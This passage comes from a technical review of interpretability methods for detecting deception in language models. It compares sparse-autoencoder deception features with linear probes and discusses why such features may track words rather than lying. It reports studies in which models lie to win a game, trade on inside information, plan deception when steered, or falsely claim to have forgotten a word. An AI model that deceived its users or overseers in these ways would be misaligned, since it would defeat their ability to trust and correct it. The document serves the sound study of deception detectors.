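Once every feature has a label, the simplest way to find deception features is to search the labels for the word "deception". The results depend heavily on how the explainer worded each label. Templeton and colleagues list ten features under "Deception and social manipulation", with descriptions mostly written by Claude. None of the descriptions contains "deception", though two contain a form of "deceive" and one contains "lying". Others describe people getting close to someone for an ulterior motive, or things that seem benign but are dangerous underneath.

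The same list includes "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic", which describes most newspaper columns, while a feature for betrayal and double-crossing appears under power-seeking. One feature is called "Treacherous turns" in the main discussion and "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event" in the list, so a literal search for "treacherous" would find it only under the first name.

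DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) relied on labels of this kind in *The Secret Agenda*. They had language models play a game in which lying about a secret role was the easiest way to win. They took features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" from Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. They also searched the labels in a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, and tested more than 100 deception-related features in total. Most of the Gemma Scope features they examined stayed inactive during the lies, and steering the Goodfire features did not stop the lying.

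This may be because some of the labels are narrow. In one version of the game, the lie was "I am a Snail". That sentence is neither political speech nor news, so a feature whose label is limited to those topics would not be expected to activate on it, even if the label were accurate. Features with narrow labels are therefore a weaker test of the method than features whose labels describe deception in general.

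### Ranking features by contrast

In the third route, researchers run honest and deceptive examples through the model and look for features that are more active on one group. This requires the same kind of labelled data as a probe, which was Greenblatt's objection in the 2024 exchange with Hubinger. Unlike a probe, which can use any direction, this method has to choose from directions that the autoencoder has already learned.

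DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts inviting it to trade on inside information, then ranked features by the absolute difference between their averages for responses that carried out the trade and for responses that refused. The most discriminative features they report are labelled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". They take these as a sign that the autoencoder captures meaningful patterns of ethical decision-making. A more ordinary explanation is that an order to buy shares states a quantity and a refusal usually doesn't. The comparison also separates trading from refusing, and a model can trade illegally without deceiving anyone.

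A raw difference also favours features with large activity levels. Suppose feature A averages 12 on deceptive examples and 10 on honest ones, with a standard deviation of 8 in each group, and feature B averages 1.0 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Feature A has the larger difference, 2 against 0.8, but feature B separates the groups much better. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation s:

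d = (average on deceptive examples − average on honest examples) / s

It gives 0.25 for feature A and 2 for feature B.

### When the chosen features track words

A large standardised difference still doesn't show what a feature responds to. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They ran worked solutions and general web text through several open-weight models, took each feature's highest activity in each 64-token passage, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. Earlier studies had used similar contrasts to identify "reasoning features".

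Next, they found the words and short phrases on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into the web text. If a feature represented reasoning, adding "wait" to an unrelated passage should hardly affect it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates became significantly more active. The test was lenient, because it counted effects as small as d = 0.2 and used the strongest result from several insertion methods. In the 14 combinations in the paper's main results, 614 of 1,400 candidates, or 44 percent, showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8).

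Ma and colleagues then took 248 of the candidates that had not responded to inserted words and asked Gemini 3 Pro to find counterexamples. It wrote passages that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages so that they no longer activated the feature. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

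No feature passed the test, but perhaps few features of any sort would, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. The main experiments did not run the same test on features with well-established meanings, so they don't show how often it rejects a correct label. Ma and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out features that mix word cues with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

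They offer a mathematical reason to expect the problem. In a simplified model, the activation on a reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is variation spread evenly over many other directions perpendicular to v₁ and to one another. Sparse coding with penalty λ reduces the size of each component by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Take a = b = 1, 100 other directions and λ = 0.4. The cue's component falls from 1 to 0.8. The rest of the activation has the same total strength on average, but each component is typically only about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so most of it disappears. The cue keeps 64 percent of its squared length, while the theorem limits the rest to about 5 percent.

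How far this applies to deception depends on how the model represents it. If the model marks every deceptive statement with one consistent direction, that direction corresponds to v₁ and the autoencoder should keep it. If the model represents lies about money, feelings and computer code in largely different ways, the autoencoder may keep only features for the words that tend to accompany them. Kumar found that probes transfer poorly between datasets, which makes the second possibility a real concern.

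The choice of examples matters too. Ma and colleagues compared texts that differ greatly in style, while honest and deceptive examples can match much more closely. With the paired instructions of the standard probe recipe, a feature for the word "dishonest" could rank first if researchers take each feature's highest activity over the whole conversation. If they read only the shared statement's tokens, a feature that responds to individual words can't separate the two versions. Obvious vocabulary is also a smaller worry in Kumar's data, because the words-only classifier did poorly there. The insider-trading comparison doesn't guard against this problem. Researchers therefore can't assume that the range of 45 to 90 percent holds for deception features, but they could run the same test on them with little compute.

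### The deception features of Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known features with such names come from Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. They mainly found features by writing a prompt about a concept and inspecting the features that activated most strongly, using autolabels as a guide. The most active features often reflected punctuation or particular words, so they also used sets of prompts, keeping features that were active on every prompt about the concept and discarding those also active on contrasting prompts. Claude wrote some of the prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good.

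*Scaling Monosemanticity* presents features for influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, biding time and hiding strength, and secrecy or discreetness, among others. The example passages are mostly about people and companies. The treacherous-turn feature responds to a company that wins users' trust and then fills its product with advertising, and the feature for biding time responds to characters waiting for revenge.

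Steering gave the labels some support. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed activity, Claude's scratchpad contained a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that the feature's direction can push Claude towards deception at this artificially high level, but not that the feature is involved when Claude lies without being steered.

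In another experiment, Claude actually made a false claim. The researchers asked it to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it has no means of doing so. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it can't forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. This was the only untruth the researchers examined closely, and the conflict feature they singled out was not labelled as deception. A search for "lying" would not have found it.

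Templeton and colleagues also compared features with very simple probes. For seven concepts, they computed a difference-of-means direction from only one or two examples on each side. Steering with this direction worked about as well as steering with the feature for two concepts. For the other five, including secrecy, only the feature changed the output usefully. They also could not interpret the probe directions from the passages that activated them most. They note that probes built from more examples might do as well as features or better, so we can learn little about full deception probes from this comparison.

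The researchers state that their work does not show any feature to be useful for safety. They would expect a model trained on many stories of betrayal to have features for betrayal, and they are more interested in when those features are active.

Suppose, for example, that a model has one feature for betrayal in stories and another for false reports about its own work.

| Text | Betrayal in stories | False report about own work |
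|---|---|---|
| A novel's account of a steward who forges his master's will | 6.0 | 0 |
| The model's accurate summary of that novel | 5.1 | 0 |
| "I ran the tests", when the model did not run them | 0 | 4.2 |
| "I ran the tests", when the model did run them | 0 | 0 |

Autolabelling on web text would probably name the first feature "deception", because the passages that activate it most strongly describe forgery and treachery. Used as a lie detector, this feature would flag the honest summary and miss the false report. The second feature would be far more useful, but few passages in web text activate it strongly, so its autolabel might come from text that activates it weakly, such as software status updates. The last two rows contain the same sentence, so only a comparison that accounts for what the model did could identify the second feature.

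The two kinds of feature can overlap in a real model. Claude's response to the secrecy feature suggests that a concept learned partly from stories can influence what the model does. But the label alone can't establish this, because specificity and sensitivity are different properties. A feature is specific if the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is reliably active when the concept is present. A detector that must not miss lies needs both. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to check specificity for a few simple features, but had more trouble measuring sensitivity.

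### How the dictionary changes the list

Which deception features researchers find also depends on which autoencoder they use. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small autoencoder is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven in the largest. A "lying" feature might likewise split into features for alibis, false advertising and cheating at cards. A probe could then resemble the broad feature in the smaller autoencoder but none of the narrow ones in the larger one.

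Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature remains in the dictionary, but a more specific one takes over some of its cases. Suppose a text about forgery has the activation h = g + s, where g is a general deception direction, s is specific to forgery, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. Two separate features rebuild h exactly at a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single forgery feature in the combined direction g + s does the same at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the general deception feature stays inactive on forgeries. Its top passages would still support the label "deception", because the forgeries it misses don't appear among them.

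Some concepts may have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary contained features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion working features. An AI assistant misleading its user was probably a rare subject in that text, so a feature for general human treachery was much more likely. The model could still represent the rare case as a combination of common features, which a search for one deception feature would miss.

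The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance, because training starts from random weights and many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, cite earlier studies in which autoencoders that differed only in the random seed learned different features. A deception feature that appears under one seed but not another may be partly an accident of training.

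Peng and colleagues argue that features are more stable than this suggests. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the features in a dictionary of around 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries. Pairs of autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. In three hierarchies, including geography, broad features sometimes disappeared as dictionaries grew, then returned alongside the specific ones at still larger sizes.

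These results suggest that splitting may be less of a permanent loss, but it is uncertain whether they apply to deception. The experiments did not use the token-by-token activations of chat models, and the theory predicts stability mainly for the features most common in the training text. Features can also repeat within one dictionary, which is a separate problem. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features that account for the most activity tend to be harder to interpret and more likely to have near-duplicates. Five features labelled "deception" may therefore be five aspects of deception or several near-copies of one direction.

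### The public dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet is a proprietary model, so outside researchers can't repeat Templeton and colleagues' experiments on it. Studies of deception have mostly used public dictionaries for open-weight models. DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma Scope and two dictionaries from Goodfire, one for Llama 3.1 8B and one for Llama 3.3 70B. Their paper calls Goodfire's tool "LlamaScope", but *Llama Scope* (2024) is a separate suite of 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, so anyone trying to repeat the experiments could easily download the wrong features.

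Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes a dictionary trained on chat data, which is closer to an assistant's normal work than web text is. It also reports that Goodfire removed about 3.5 percent of the 70B dictionary's features and 30 percent of the 8B dictionary's. These figures combine inactive features with ones the company considered harmful, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. If a search of the 8B labels finds no feature for some kind of fraud, Goodfire may have removed it as harmful.

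According to a notice added to the same page in February 2026, Goodfire has deprecated the interface and the API through which other programs could use the features. Goodfire released the dictionaries openly in January 2025, and Neuronpedia's *fall update* added autolabels and browsing pages for the 70B version. Researchers can still compute the features' activity and write their own steering code, but it is harder to reproduce the original label search or to work out which activity levels correspond to the settings of −1 and +1 that DeLeeuw and colleagues used in Goodfire's tool.

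A feature's label can be rewritten without any change to the feature. The same Neuronpedia update refreshed the autolabels for Gemma Scope, so a feature labelled "deception and manipulation" in one study may now have another description. A replicable report needs to give the model, layer, dictionary and feature number, along with the label's wording at the time.

Features and probes are hard to compare in practice when they come from different layers. Neuronpedia lists Goodfire's 70B dictionary at layer 50, while Casademunt and colleagues' probe uses layer 22 of the same model. A fair comparison would require training a new probe at layer 50 or a new autoencoder at layer 22.

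## Three tests of whether a feature and a probe are the same

A feature and a probe could agree in direction, activity or effect, and each kind of agreement needs its own measure. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define all three measures for pairs of features, which they call latents. They wanted to compare autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, but the definitions are a good starting point for probes too.

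### Three kinds of similarity between features

Let j and k be two features at the same layer of the same model, with decoder directions scaled to length 1. Their decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between the directions:

dⱼ·dₖ

Activation similarity compares their activity levels over a body of text, with E standing for the average over its tokens:

E[fⱼfₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] · E[fₖ²])

This measure is 0 if the features are never active on the same token, and 1 if their activity levels are always in the same proportion.

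Causal similarity compares the effects of ablating each feature. Let F(h) be the output that the remaining layers compute from the activation h, such as the model's scores for every possible next token. Ablating feature j changes the output by

eⱼ = F(h − fⱼdⱼ) − F(h)

and the causal similarity of the two features is

E[eⱼ·eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² · E‖eₖ‖²)

A value of 1 means the two ablations push the output in the same direction on every token, up to a constant factor, and −1 means they push it in opposite directions. Decoder similarity depends only on the autoencoder's weights, but the other two measures also depend on the text, so a pair of features may be similar on news articles and dissimilar on conversations.

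### Direction and activity can disagree completely

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity put no limits on each other. The proof consists of two small constructions.

In the first case, every activation lies along a single direction g, and its strength z varies by token. One feature has activity z only when z is at most 2, and the other has activity z only when z is above 2. Both have decoder direction g, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Together they reconstruct every activation exactly. If g were a deception direction, one feature might cover mild evasions and the other outright lies.

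In the second construction, the activation is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. Two features both have activity z, but one has decoder direction g₁ and the other g₂, so their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0. Something like this could happen if one feature represented lying, another represented role-play, and every lie in the dataset was part of a role-play.

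These constructions show that both patterns are possible, not that training tends to produce them. An ordinary ReLU encoder can't create the first pattern, because its output can't rise with z and then drop to zero. A sparsity penalty discourages the second, because it favours merging features that always occur together. Feature splitting can produce a milder version of the first. Suppose a narrow feature keeps the broad feature's direction and takes over one quarter of its squared activity. The narrow feature then has a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0.5 with the original broad feature.

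### Why causal similarity depends on both

For a small change v in the activation, the output changes by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each entry of h. Ablating feature j changes the activation by −fⱼdⱼ, so eⱼ is roughly −fⱼJdⱼ. If J is the same for every token, only the activity levels vary, and the average splits into two factors:

E[eⱼ·eₖ] ≈ E[fⱼfₖ] × (Jdⱼ·Jdₖ)

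Dividing by the sizes of the effects gives

causal similarity ≈ activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The last factor is the cosine between the decoder directions after J transforms them. Two features that are never active together therefore have a causal similarity of 0, even if their directions are identical.

The transformation can also change the angle greatly. If later layers respond only to the sum of two perpendicular directions, both directions have the same effect. Nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects. For example, if d₁ points along u + 0.1v and d₂ along u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between d₁ and d₂ is 0.98. But if the later layers do not respond to u, only the v components affect the output, and these have opposite signs.

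Language models are not linear, so J varies between tokens, and ablating a feature may be too large a change for the first-order approximation to be accurate. In an example from the paper, the output is z + Kz³ and z starts at 0. The slope there is 1, so by the approximation, lowering z by 1 should lower the output by 1, but the output falls by 1 + K, which is 11 if K is 10. Researchers have to run the ablations to find the causal similarity in a real model.

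### Extending the measures to a probe

Suvorikova and colleagues compare features only with other features, so applying their definitions to a probe requires some choices.

The geometric test is the most direct. It uses the cosine between the probe's weight vector and the feature's decoder direction:

w·dᵢ / (‖w‖ ‖dᵢ‖)

For comparing activity, the ordinary correlation between the probe's score and the feature's activity over the same tokens is better than the uncentred similarity defined above, because correlation subtracts each average first. This hardly matters for two features that are inactive on most tokens, but a probe's score contains an arbitrary constant b, and changing b would change the uncentred similarity. For example, two independent quantities with averages of 3 and standard deviations of 1 have an uncentred similarity of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.

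Correlation can also understate agreement. Suppose that the probe's scores follow a bell curve and that a feature is active, always at the same level, on exactly the 1 percent of tokens with the highest scores. The two tools agree perfectly on which tokens to flag, but their correlation is only 0.27 because the score also varies over the 99 percent of tokens on which the feature is zero. It would help to also report an AUROC that treats the tokens on which the feature is active as the positive class, which would be 1.0 here.

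For the causal test, researchers need a way to remove the probe's direction. Writing ŵ for w scaled to length 1, the usual edit replaces h with

h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

They can then compare the resulting output changes with those from ablating the feature. The first-order product still holds, with ŵ·h replacing one of the activity levels. Since ŵ·h can be negative, the first factor can now be negative too.

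This edit subtracts a multiple of w from the activation. But w was trained to be used in a dot product with activations, and a vector that works well for that may work poorly when subtracted.

### Reading directions and writing directions

The plain cosine test compares a probe's weight vector with a feature's decoder direction. The weight vector is a reading direction, and its dot product with the activation gives a score. When the feature is active, its decoder direction is added to the activation, which makes it a writing direction.

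Brain researchers ran into this problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls reading directions filters and writing directions patterns. In its simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets as large a weight as the first although it contains none of the signal, so a surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

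The irrelevant channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in the first channel, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and raises the correlation to 0.92, because the second channel helps cancel noise in the first.

*The Geometry of Truth* describes this tilt for logistic regression. Part of w in a deception probe may similarly cancel the effect of the conversation's topic.

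### A perfect probe at the wrong angle

Suppose a model's activations have two entries and combine two features. The deception feature has decoder direction d₁ = (1, 0), and an unrelated feature, say for formal language, has d₂ = (0.8, 0.6). The features' activities, f₁ and f₂, are independent and have the same variance, and the activation is h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂.

Now take a probe with w = (0.6, −0.8). Its score, leaving out the constant, is

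w·h = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) = 0.6f₁ + 0f₂

The probe's output has a correlation of 1 with the deception feature, but the cosine between w and d₁ is only 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. For the probe to be unaffected by formal language, w has to be perpendicular to d₂, so it can't point in the same direction as d₁.

The closer d₂ is to d₁, the larger the angle between the perfect probe and d₁. With d₂ = (0.96, 0.28), the perfect probe is (0.28, −0.96), and its cosine with d₁ falls to 0.28, although its output still has a correlation of 1 with f₁.

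Using d₁ itself as the probe gives the opposite result. In the original example, the probe's score is f₁ + 0.8f₂, so formal language adds noise and the score's correlation with f₁ drops to 0.78.

| Second feature d₂ | Probe | Cosine with d₁ | Correlation with f₁ | Adding the probe's vector is the same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.60 | 1.00 | adding 1.67d₁ and removing 1.33d₂ |
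| (0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.28 | 1.00 | adding 3.57d₁ and removing 3.43d₂ |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.78 | adding 1d₁ |

The last column matters for steering because adding the first probe's vector to make the model more deceptive also removes a good deal of formal language. If the text then changes, it is hard to tell which of the two changes caused it.

In this example, the result of the causal test depends on how later layers use the two entries. Removing the probe's direction subtracts f₁ × (0.36, −0.48), while ablating the deception feature subtracts f₁ × (1, 0). The causal similarity is 0.6 if both entries affect the output separately and equally, and 1 if later layers use only the first entry. In the second case, removing the probe's direction has only 36 percent of the effect of ablating the feature. Cosine similarity doesn't measure this difference in size, so researchers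 should also report the size of each effect.

A feature also has a reading direction, the encoder vector eᵢ. An encoder that isolated f₁ in the first example would need e₁ = (1, −1.33), which is parallel to the probe. Comparing w with eᵢ is therefore a fairer geometric test than comparing it with dᵢ. The test is still not fully reliable, because quite different reading directions can give nearly the same scores, as can happen with two probes.

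### The covariance correction

The other solution is to convert the probe's weights into a writing direction. Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a single score, the corresponding pattern is

a ∝ Σw

where Σ is again the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the probe's score. The vector therefore describes how the activation tends to change when the score rises, which is what a writing direction should do.

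In the first example, the rows of Σ are (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), up to a common factor. Multiplying by w gives

Σw = (1.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8, 0.48 × 0.6 − 0.36 × 0.8) = (0.6, 0)

which points along d₁. The correction has recovered the deception feature's direction from a probe that was 53 degrees away from it. It leaves the direction of any weight vector unchanged only if the entries of the activation are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is unlikely in a language model.

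Whether to apply the correction depends on how the researchers fitted the probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show this for the linear discriminant, a classifier with weights Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means and Σ_W is the covariance within the classes. The correction multiplies these weights by the full covariance Σ, which is Σ_W plus a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ. The first term gives Δμ and the second adds a positive multiple of Δμ, so the correction turns a discriminant probe into a difference-of-means probe.

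A difference-of-means probe is therefore already a writing direction. Multiplying it by Σ would tilt it towards the directions in which the activations vary most. In the example, d₁ would become (1.64, 0.48), which has a cosine of 0.96 with the original d₁. A logistic regression probe needs to be multiplied by Σ, and the result should be close, but not exactly equal, to the difference of means.

Real probes behave much as this predicts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) fitted 150 logistic regression probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether inserting an activation from the model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. The median cosine between the probe weights and the corrected vector was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The median cosine between the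 corrected vector and the difference of means was 0.99.

These probes are unrelated to deception, but if a deception probe had the same geometry, a feature that perfectly matched the probe's corrected vector would have a cosine of only 0.2 or 0.3 with the probe's raw weights. The raw weights were also less stable than the corrected vectors. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe on five overlapping sets of questions and compared the two most different versions. The median cosine between the two was 0.82 to 0.84 for the raw weights and 0.99 for the corrected vectors.

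The best direction for detecting a concept can be worse than others at steering the model's behaviour, depending on the concept. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions running from a discriminant probe to the difference of means, and tested each one for detection and steering in three models. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best detectors of true answers and positive reviews had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means had 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

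The correction can't fix a probe that detects the wrong thing. If a probe responds to an instruction to lie, Σw will approximate the writing direction of the instruction. Σw also includes the directions of anything that tends to accompany the signal. If f₁ and f₂ had a correlation of 0.5 in the example, the corrected vector would be proportional to d₁ + 0.5d₂, and its cosine would be 0.98 with the deception feature and 0.91 with the formal language feature. Haufe and colleagues note more generally that a pattern is only as correct as the assumptions behind the classifier it comes from.

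### How large a cosine chance produces

Random vectors with many entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) made this piece of folklore precise. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√n. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, so the typical size is 1/√3584, or about 0.017.

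Researchers who search a whole dictionary for the best match need a higher baseline. The largest of m random cosines is roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

This gives about 0.07 for 16,384 features and about 0.08 for 262,144. A cosine of 0.28 is about 17 times the typical chance value but corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees, so two directions can be clearly related and still far from identical.

This baseline is too low for real activations, which vary much more along some directions than others. Decoder directions and corrected probes both tend to point towards high-variance directions. If both lay entirely within the same 100 dimensions, the typical cosine would be 0.1 and the best of 16,384 features would reach about 0.4 by chance. A stricter control is to train a probe on shuffled labels, or on a distinction unrelated to deception, and apply the same correction and search.

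The activity test needs a similar control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scores its prompts with random directions as well as with its probe, to measure how much correlation a finite sample produces alone. Anthropic's experiment with random directions shows that this baseline can be high.

### Low cosines and strong effects

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested how well decoder cosine similarity predicts causal links between features. They looked for groups of three features: one in the residual stream before a layer, one in the update that part of the layer adds, and a target in the residual stream afterwards. They ablated the update feature and counted the effect as strong if the target's activity changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

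In Pythia-160M, a small research model, 38,125 of 262,735 candidate groups had strong effects. In 88.0 percent of these, both earlier features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the target. The share was 53.6 percent in Gemma 3 4B, where the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates. According to the paper, two features can jointly push the activation into the region where the target is active, even if neither points in the target's direction.

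Strong effects were still more common when the cosine was high. In Pythia, 70 percent of the ablations had a strong effect when the update feature's cosine with the target was at least 0.7. The published counts imply a rate of about 14 percent for the remaining groups. These experiments tested whether one feature influences another, not whether two features are equivalent, so the percentages don't carry over to probes. But the results are a good reason not to conclude from a low cosine alone that a deception feature and a probe have unrelated effects.

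### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

The probe and the autoencoder must be trained on activations from the same point in the same layer of the same model. A public autoencoder isn't enough reason to choose a layer, because the probe may be weak there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which decomposes probes for instructed deception into sparse features, cites earlier results in which such probes were most accurate around layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B.

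The probe and the decoder direction must also be in the same units. Many researchers standardise activations before fitting a probe, dividing each entry by its standard deviation. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the fitted weights by the same standard deviations before computing cosines, to express them in the units of the original activations. Without this step, the angle between the probe and a decoder direction would partly reflect the scaling.

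The probe's scores and the feature's activity levels should come from the same tokens. If one study averages a probe's score over a response and another takes a feature's highest activity in it, a disagreement may come from the averaging. The choice of text also affects both the correlation and Σ. Even with fixed autoencoders, Suvorikova and colleagues found slightly different levels of agreement on children's stories about animals and about families, at least in their smallest model. Those two sets of stories are far more alike than ordinary web text and conversations in which a model lies. The natural choice for Σ is the covariance over the examples used to fit the probe, since those are the activations on which its weights had to cancel noise. Repeating the calculation on ordinary conversations would show how much the corrected vector depends on this choice.

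Finally, researchers should choose the best-matching feature on one set of examples and measure its agreement with the probe on another. For the causal test, they should also match the two edits by their side effects on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, because a large enough edit in almost any direction will change what a model writes.

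## Breaking a probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can break a probe's weight vector into sparse autoencoder features, ablate the features that matter most to the probe, and see whether the model's behavior changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a truth probe, in a task where the model is told to lie. The features most closely aligned with the probe had only a modest effect on the model's answers. A different set with the same number of features had almost as much effect as the probe's whole direction.

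### From true statements to instructed lies

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, designed the probe to correct a known failure. Probes trained on affirmative sentences, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", often can't separate true from false once the sentences contain "not". Bürger and colleagues describe the activation at the end of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τt_G + τp·t_P

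Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation therefore contains +t_G for every true statement and −t_G for every false one, with or without a "not". The sign of t_P also depends on negation: it is positive for true affirmative and false negated statements, and negative for the other two kinds.

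The averages for true and false statements therefore differ by 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative sentences and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns t_G + t_P. When it scores negated sentences, the gap between true and false is

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

This is zero if the two directions have equal length, and negative if t_P is longer.

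Bürger and colleagues fit both directions by least squares, using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. If true and false statements are also equally common, t_G is half the difference between the average true and average false activations, once each topic's average is subtracted. t_G is then a difference-of-means probe, which is already a writing direction.

In Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues' full classifier adds a direction for polarity and fits a logistic regression to the two scores. After training on simple facts, it also distinguished lies from truthful replies in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, with 93.8 percent accuracy. One author labelled the 208 replies by hand, and the test left out the 104 that were ambiguous or fit neither category. Moustafa and colleagues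 still use a probe built on truth and polarity directions as a baseline for detecting deception.

Tiwari and colleagues applied t_G to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in a task from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The model reads a statement and replies "True" or "False", and every prompt in the main experiment told it to answer incorrectly. The researchers took activations from layer 20, at the last token before the reply, and decomposed the probe with a dictionary of 16,384 features from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Gemma Scope consists mostly of dictionaries trained on base models, which have had no instruction tuning, but it also includes some for the instruction-tuned 9B model.

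At layer 20, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. That doesn't make it a deception probe of the kind described earlier, because its score depends on whether the user's statement is true, and whether the model is lying also depends on its reply. All the prompts also contain the same instruction, so there is no honest condition to compare with.

### How the score splits

Write ε for the reconstruction error, so that h = ĥ + ε. Putting the autoencoder's formula for ĥ into the probe's score gives

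w·h + b = (b + w·c) + f₁(w·d₁) + … + fₙ(w·dₙ) + w·ε

The equation is exact. Each feature contributes its activity multiplied by w·dᵢ, and the last term is the contribution from the reconstruction error. Ablating a set of features lowers the score by exactly the sum of their contributions.

Taking the dot product w·dᵢ avoids two problems with feeding w into the encoder to see which features become active. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found both problems in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, where they fed in a difference-of-means vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The most active feature had a level of 95.0, but the same feature reached 89.1 when they fed in a vector of zeros, so the encoder's constants produced nearly all of the original result. The encoder also can't return a negative number, so it couldn't give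 negative values to the 51.2 percent of features involved that were more active on the prompts without the behaviour.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the absolute value of w·dᵢ, which does not depend on how active each feature is. Suppose one feature has w·dᵢ = 0.4 but is inactive on these prompts, and another has w·dᵢ = 0.05 and an activity of 30. The first ranks far higher, even though it contributes nothing to the score and the second contributes 1.5.

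Overlap between decoder directions also complicates the ranking. In the earlier example of a probe equal to d₁, the formal language feature has w·d₂ = 0.8. It would rank high because its activity raises the probe's score, even though the probe consists only of d₁.

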